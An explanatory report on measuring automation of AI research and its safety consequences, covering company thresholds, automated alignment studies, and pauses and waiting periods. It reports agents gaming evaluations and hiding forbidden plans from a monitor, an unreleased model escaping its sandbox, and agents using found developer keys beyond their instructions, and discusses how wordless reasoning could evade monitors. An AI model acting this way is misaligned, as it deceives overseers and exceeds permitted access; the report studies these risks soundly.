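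The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses measures of both speed and replacement. AI reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so a company with Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration could reasonably argue that it has or hasn't reached the acceleration level. The cost condition is sensible, because a system that can do a team's work at a thousand times the price wouldn't change how the company does research.

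### What each kind of definition can miss

A threshold based on observed speed is likely to trigger late. Suppose the rate of progress doubles on January 1 and a company compares its average over the past twelve months with the old rate. The average will be only 1.25 times the old rate at the end of March and 1.5 times at the end of June. It won't reach twice the old rate until the end of December, when the company will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

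A shorter period would show a change sooner, but the measurement would be noisier because companies release only a few models a year. Even with a year of data, the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company couldn't use these figures to say with confidence whether its pace had doubled.

Anthropic's use of expectations is an improvement because it deals with the delay, but outsiders can't check an expectation until the future models exist. A cautious company can use its expectations to declare early, but a less cautious one could cite equally private expectations to avoid declaring at all.

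Measures of speed can also miss AI discoveries. If a chip shortage slowed progress while AI systems found enough new methods to make up for it, overall progress would look unchanged. Conversely, agents that only execute known approaches very quickly might double the pace without discovering anything. This may not matter for a safety policy meant to warn that dangerous abilities are arriving sooner, but it matters more to a forecaster who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue once execution is no longer the bottleneck.

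Thresholds based on doing a person's job have the opposite problem. AlphaEvolve made discoveries in 2025 but could not have done an entry-level researcher's job, because it could only improve programs that came with a verifier. A later agent might devise excellent training methods but still forget a page limit halfway through a long project. Entry-level researchers also spend much of their time implementing other people's ideas, so a system could replace them without being able to discover much.

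The AI Futures Project's comparisons don't require a list of every task in a job, but they have to remain thought experiments because no company is going to dismiss all its engineers to test them. Companies can survey their staff, as OpenAI did, but people find it hard to judge how they would manage without tools they use all day.

### Companies as their own judges

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for grading its own work by a definition it had written. OpenAI had a clear incentive to announce success that month, because it had promised the intern by then. Anthropic has an incentive not to announce that it has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, because crossing one brings obligations. A company's incentives are mixed when it writes a prospectus, because some investors may welcome news that research is accelerating, but the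 company also has a legal duty to warn them of risks.

Even an honest company can underestimate its models. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small, but such omissions make a model look less capable, and further from a threshold, than it is.

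The companies have reasonable arguments for doing much of the measuring themselves, since they have the records and the best measures require detailed knowledge of internal work. OpenAI says that code output is easy to count but hard to interpret, while success on real research tasks is more informative but complex to measure. It argues that all frontier companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the concern is that AI is advancing too fast, the risk of helping other developers is a serious reason not to publish a list of the research methods that work best.

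Outside review makes it harder for a company to fool itself, but the public still has to trust the reviewers' judgment when the company redacts most of the evidence. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it the model use it needed for free. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

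### Indicators that could improve the judgment

Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They designed the indicators to be used together because each is misleading alone. The table groups them by how a company would collect them.

| Method | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for behavior the developer doesn't want; the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability |
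| Staff surveys | AI use and gains in productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company-wide figures | The number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company uses its compute; compute's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

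AI's role in high-stakes decisions is the most relevant of these to discovery. A company would survey the people involved each time it set research priorities or approved a major training run. If AI systems had proposed the chosen option and people had only approved it, that would be much better evidence that AI was directing the research than the amount of code AI writes. Respondents may not remember where an idea came from, though, especially after discussing it with an agent for hours.

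Toner and colleagues suggest two other measures. Companies could estimate the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. They could also compare the amount of compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the amount used for those designed mainly by people. The second is easier to measure, and it shows how much managers trust an agent's research taste when a poor choice would waste scarce compute.

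Companies may be reluctant to publish some of this. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to receive sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide averages, and that outside groups estimate what they can from public sources. Averages would protect companies' secrets but could hide that one company had moved far ahead of the rest.

Toner and colleagues warned that better data might not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau, because people on both sides at their workshop could explain away evidence against their view.

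AI models in 2025 had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of everything else. The person who expects slow progress can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

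Participants also had different views of how automation would change people's work. In one, a fixed set of human tasks shrinks until nothing remains. In another, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, researchers keep finding new work that AI can't yet do. In that case, a company could automate everything its researchers did in 2024 and still need them in 2028. AI could therefore meet any threshold defined by a present-day job, including Anthropic's old entry-level one, while companies still need human researchers. Companies could check for this by recording which new tasks their researchers take on as agents take over the old ones.

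Toner and colleagues also rank research abilities in four levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. TasteVal, MLS-Bench and similar tests have since begun to cover ideas, but no good test exists for leading a research program over several years. Direct evidence of that ability may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each level to the next. This could give earlier warning if the last step isn't much harder or easier than the earlier ones.

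## What crossing the line would mean for safety

AI companies attach safeguards to their thresholds because they expect automated research to make AI harder to control. Some arguments for this expectation depend on AI making discoveries, while others apply equally to agents that only carry out people's ideas very quickly.

### People as a check on development

When people choose what to build and judge the results, someone can refuse a dangerous project. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people there still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If AI systems took over both choosing projects and judging results, a flaw in their goals could affect both what they built and how they judged it, and people outside the process might not notice.

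Anthropic worries most about misbehavior when models build their own successors. Today's models rarely misbehave, but misbehavior could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation until people lose control.

Whether misbehavior compounds depends on how much of it people catch. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, and each successor would misbehave 1.5 times as often if nobody intervened. After six generations, the rate would be about one in 880. If reviewers halved that increased rate in each generation, it would fall to about one in 56,000. The argument therefore assumes that people catch a good share of the problems now and that nothing equally effective would replace those people.

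People are an imperfect check, though, and AI can improve on them in places. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and the company found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them. A company could also keep a few important decisions for people, such as whether to start a core training run, and leave the rest to AI. If research became fully automated, Anthropic would expect most human effort to move to oversight and verification.

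Human oversight of AI research works only while the people making the decisions understand them. Someone who approves a training run after reading a summary from the system that designed it can veto the run but has little information for deciding whether to. Reviewers could also fall behind on research plans, just as Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Methods without a track record

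Developers know a lot about how familiar training methods go wrong because many people have used them. A newly discovered method has no such record, and it may also defeat safety measures designed for older ones. For example, some monitoring systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If an AI researcher found a more efficient design that reasoned without words, models might improve while leaving these systems much less to read.

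AI discoveries could also be unusually hard to understand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. Research would then improve results without people understanding why. The paper suggests training agents to explain their work clearly. But so far the team has found its agents' ideas understandable, and checking them took far less time than people would have needed to come up with them.

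People also adopt methods before they fully understand them. The Transformer beat earlier models on a translation test, but its inventors could learn little from that about what much larger versions would do. But AI could produce many more discoveries than people do. A company that adopts one major new method a year can study it for months, but at one a week it would have to approve most of them based on their test scores.

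This argument depends more than any of the others on AI moving from implementing known approaches to discovering better ones. It applies only weakly to the agents tested in early 2026, because they rarely devised new methods.

### Less time to respond to a warning

When a model shows a worrying behavior, its developer has to reproduce it, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. Suppose this takes three months. If a new model arrives every six months, the fix is ready before the next one. If progress becomes four times as fast, two more capable models will have arrived by the time the fix is ready, possibly with the same fault.

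In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow capability growth so that prevention could keep up.

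Some safety work could speed up along with AI research, since agents that write training code can also write tests and search for the causes of faults, but other steps are hard to shorten. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a company that produced a leading model every two months would have replaced its model before such a review was finished. A fault that appears only after months of use would still take months to appear.

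This argument holds even if agents discover nothing. If they double the pace of progress by building and running other people's experiments, developers have half as long to respond.

### AI evidence about AI

Developers judge whether a new model is safe from tests, audits and analyses, and agents can already do much of that work. If agents evaluate their own successors, the developer relies on evidence from systems that may be untrustworthy.

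*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. It focuses on the risk that the research might look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, which could happen even if every agent were honest. It sets aside deliberate sabotage by agents, as well as cases where agents and people fail to find a solution but know that they have failed.

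They argue that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and that people can't supervise many of these tasks reliably. Automated research would therefore contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving the developer confident in a model that wasn't safe.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may all make the same errors. Suppose five agents check a safety argument, and each misses one in ten serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one error in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, together they may still miss one in ten, no fewer than one agent would alone.

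Developers can reduce this risk by using different models as reviewers, keeping some test data away from the agents, and planting errors to see how many the reviewers find. But planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone has already thought of. Human researchers also share blind spots. For example, the scaling rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 wasn't corrected until the Chinchilla study two years later. That mistake mainly wasted computing power, but a mistake about whether a model is safe might be discovered only after the model has done harm.

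### Why some safety research is hard to score

OpenAI says it is developing automated research partly because an automated AI researcher can also do safety and alignment research. Such a system could help solve alignment, protect critical infrastructure and build defenses against dangerous agents. OpenAI also concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

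How much an automated researcher would help depends largely on whether anyone can score its work. Work on some safety problems is easy to score. For example, a researcher can measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, by asking a model questions with known answers while a simulated user insists on a wrong answer, then counting how often the model agrees.

Such a count is impossible when people don't have the answers. One example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check. Another is eliciting a model's knowledge when no other source can confirm it. The TASTE study found that experienced safety researchers often disagree even about which proposals deserve effort.

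Rare failures are easy to recognize but take many tests to find. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. An agent that compared 150 training methods this way would need 45 million tasks. Some failures also have no test because nobody has seen them yet.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents working on a safety problem that it had set up so that results could be scored. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model takes the person's role and labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to learn the task properly instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

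Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, while one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

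The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 97%. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing.

The agents outperformed the two researchers but weren't cheaper. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, which would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that a later Anthropic study paid its human researchers. That is nearly as much as the agents cost. The comparison also doesn't show how well people would have done at inventing methods, because the researchers were tuning published ones while the agents were free to devise their own.

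One of the agents' methods recovered 75% of the gap by discarding half of the training examples. It kept those whose labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Wen and colleagues considered this one of the more alien ideas, and they had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

Besides the problem and the score, the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. The agents did much better with these directions. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own answers.

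The agents also took evaluation shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score, so an agent could learn a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the luckiest. On a programming task, agents ran the code to find out whether it was correct, so they did not need the weak teacher. Only very strict limits on submissions prevented this.

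The results carried over only partly to other tasks and to a larger model. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. The researchers also tested one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of random variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one way of doing so.

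The study shows that agents can find new methods for a safety problem once someone has defined a numerical score for it. But the score relied on correct labels that the researchers withheld. People supervising a system smarter than themselves would not have those labels, so they couldn't use this score to choose a method. They would have to trust that a method that worked on small models would also work on their system, and the production test is a reason to be cautious about assuming that.

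### Ten measurable failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that researchers already know how to measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
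| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
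| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and saw how each attempt scored on three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed, combined across benchmarks with a geometric mean, as in MLS-Bench.

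The controls addressed several problems from the April study. Agents never saw the test questions. A further benchmark was hidden from them entirely, and the operating system blocked access to its data. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and that the agent wasn't copying a stronger model or using benchmark data.

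The leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases, they reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through longer scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. But in tests on sycophancy, the full version of the harness closed only 23% to 29% of the distance to perfect behavior.

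Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents had the same advantage in RE-Bench. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

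Starting an agent from a person's idea didn't help in this study, even when five agents each got a different idea. That seems to conflict with the April result, in which varied starting points helped a great deal. The literature survey may explain the difference, since it gave every agent a range of published approaches to begin with.

Most of the work was closer to implementing known approaches than to discovering better ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on better versions of its own answers, and on power seeking, 95% used a standard technique that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. The researchers also ran two agents that could test only ideas a judge rated as novel enough. Their methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audit the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two cases can't establish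 a pattern, but the sycophancy result is an example of what people fear from unfamiliar methods, which is that they will do well on the tests they were optimized for and worse on a broader one.

After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, also invented the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps. The hidden benchmark is a better safeguard, because an agent can't raise its score there through persuasion.

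In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is closer than the April study to the situation that matters, in which a model helps align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly, so the 65% may partly reflect fitting the audit. The early version had also received some alignment-related training beforehand.

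### Whether safety research can keep pace

The two studies make OpenAI's case more plausible for problems that researchers can measure. They are much weaker evidence about other problems, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people struggle to supervise.

If agents mainly speed up work that can be scored, safety research could fall behind capabilities research even as both get faster. Suppose such work makes up 90% of capabilities research and 60% of safety research, and agents do it ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 2.2 times as fast. To restore the old balance, a company would need to put about 2.4 times as much effort into safety, assuming that progress is proportional to effort.

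Nobody has measured these shares, but Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect them to differ. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about 30 minutes to train. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to see one failure. Capabilities researchers often get feedback sooner.

Companies can respond by giving their staff different work. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to agents frees researchers for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. Someone also has to design more tests, which they see as the new bottleneck. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work as part of its slowdown in November, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

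### Harm from agents that only implement

A company that waited for AI to make discoveries before adding safeguards would be too late for some risks. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The incident also involved a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

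In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents used developer keys they had found to get data from the Department of Education, although they gathered only public information. Others reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online.

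Collecting information from websites requires no original research ideas. The agents caused trouble because they used their skills and access in ways nobody had asked for. Agents like these can also speed up research that people direct, leaving developers less time to respond to warnings.

People noticed these incidents and stepped in, but that may be harder once AI systems choose and judge the research themselves. The two situations therefore have different safeguards. Isolation, monitoring and limits on access help with agents that exceed their instructions, whatever their role in research. Limits on how soon a model can work on its successors are aimed at the feedback loop.

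### Pauses and waiting periods

OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Some other research continued or resumed under tighter controls. In early August, OpenAI imposed extra restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible cyber abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Restricting one model may therefore barely reduce the total amount of research. OpenAI paused training again in September after the government website incidents.

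Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down without stopping. As a precaution, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January because it decided they required better alignment and security than it had at the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and postponed full internal use of one leading model. Security matters more when a model can do research, because anyone who steals its weights gets an automated researcher without the safeguards.

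Anthropic also gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wants the law to require this access, along with risk assessments whenever a company starts training a leading model or using it internally. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover automated research, which can begin months earlier.

The measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei suggests that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

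During a waiting period, researchers still have the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. A 14-day wait slows progress most when the feedback loop is running fastest, because it takes up a third of a six-week generation but only about 8% of a six-month one. It also gives the company time to test a model before letting it work on the next, though two weeks is short compared with the eleven weeks METR needed.

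The table shows the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these measures would gain, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the automation of AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
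| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent support. They also note that Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", far more than either waiting period would provide.

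These estimates measure only time. If Anthropic's weights are safer in January than they were in November, the delay has done some good even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The delay is also a competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics think the situation calls for a full stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little isn't enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international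 agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It acknowledged that verifying this would be difficult, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Limits on automated research could be even harder to verify, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to run research agents.
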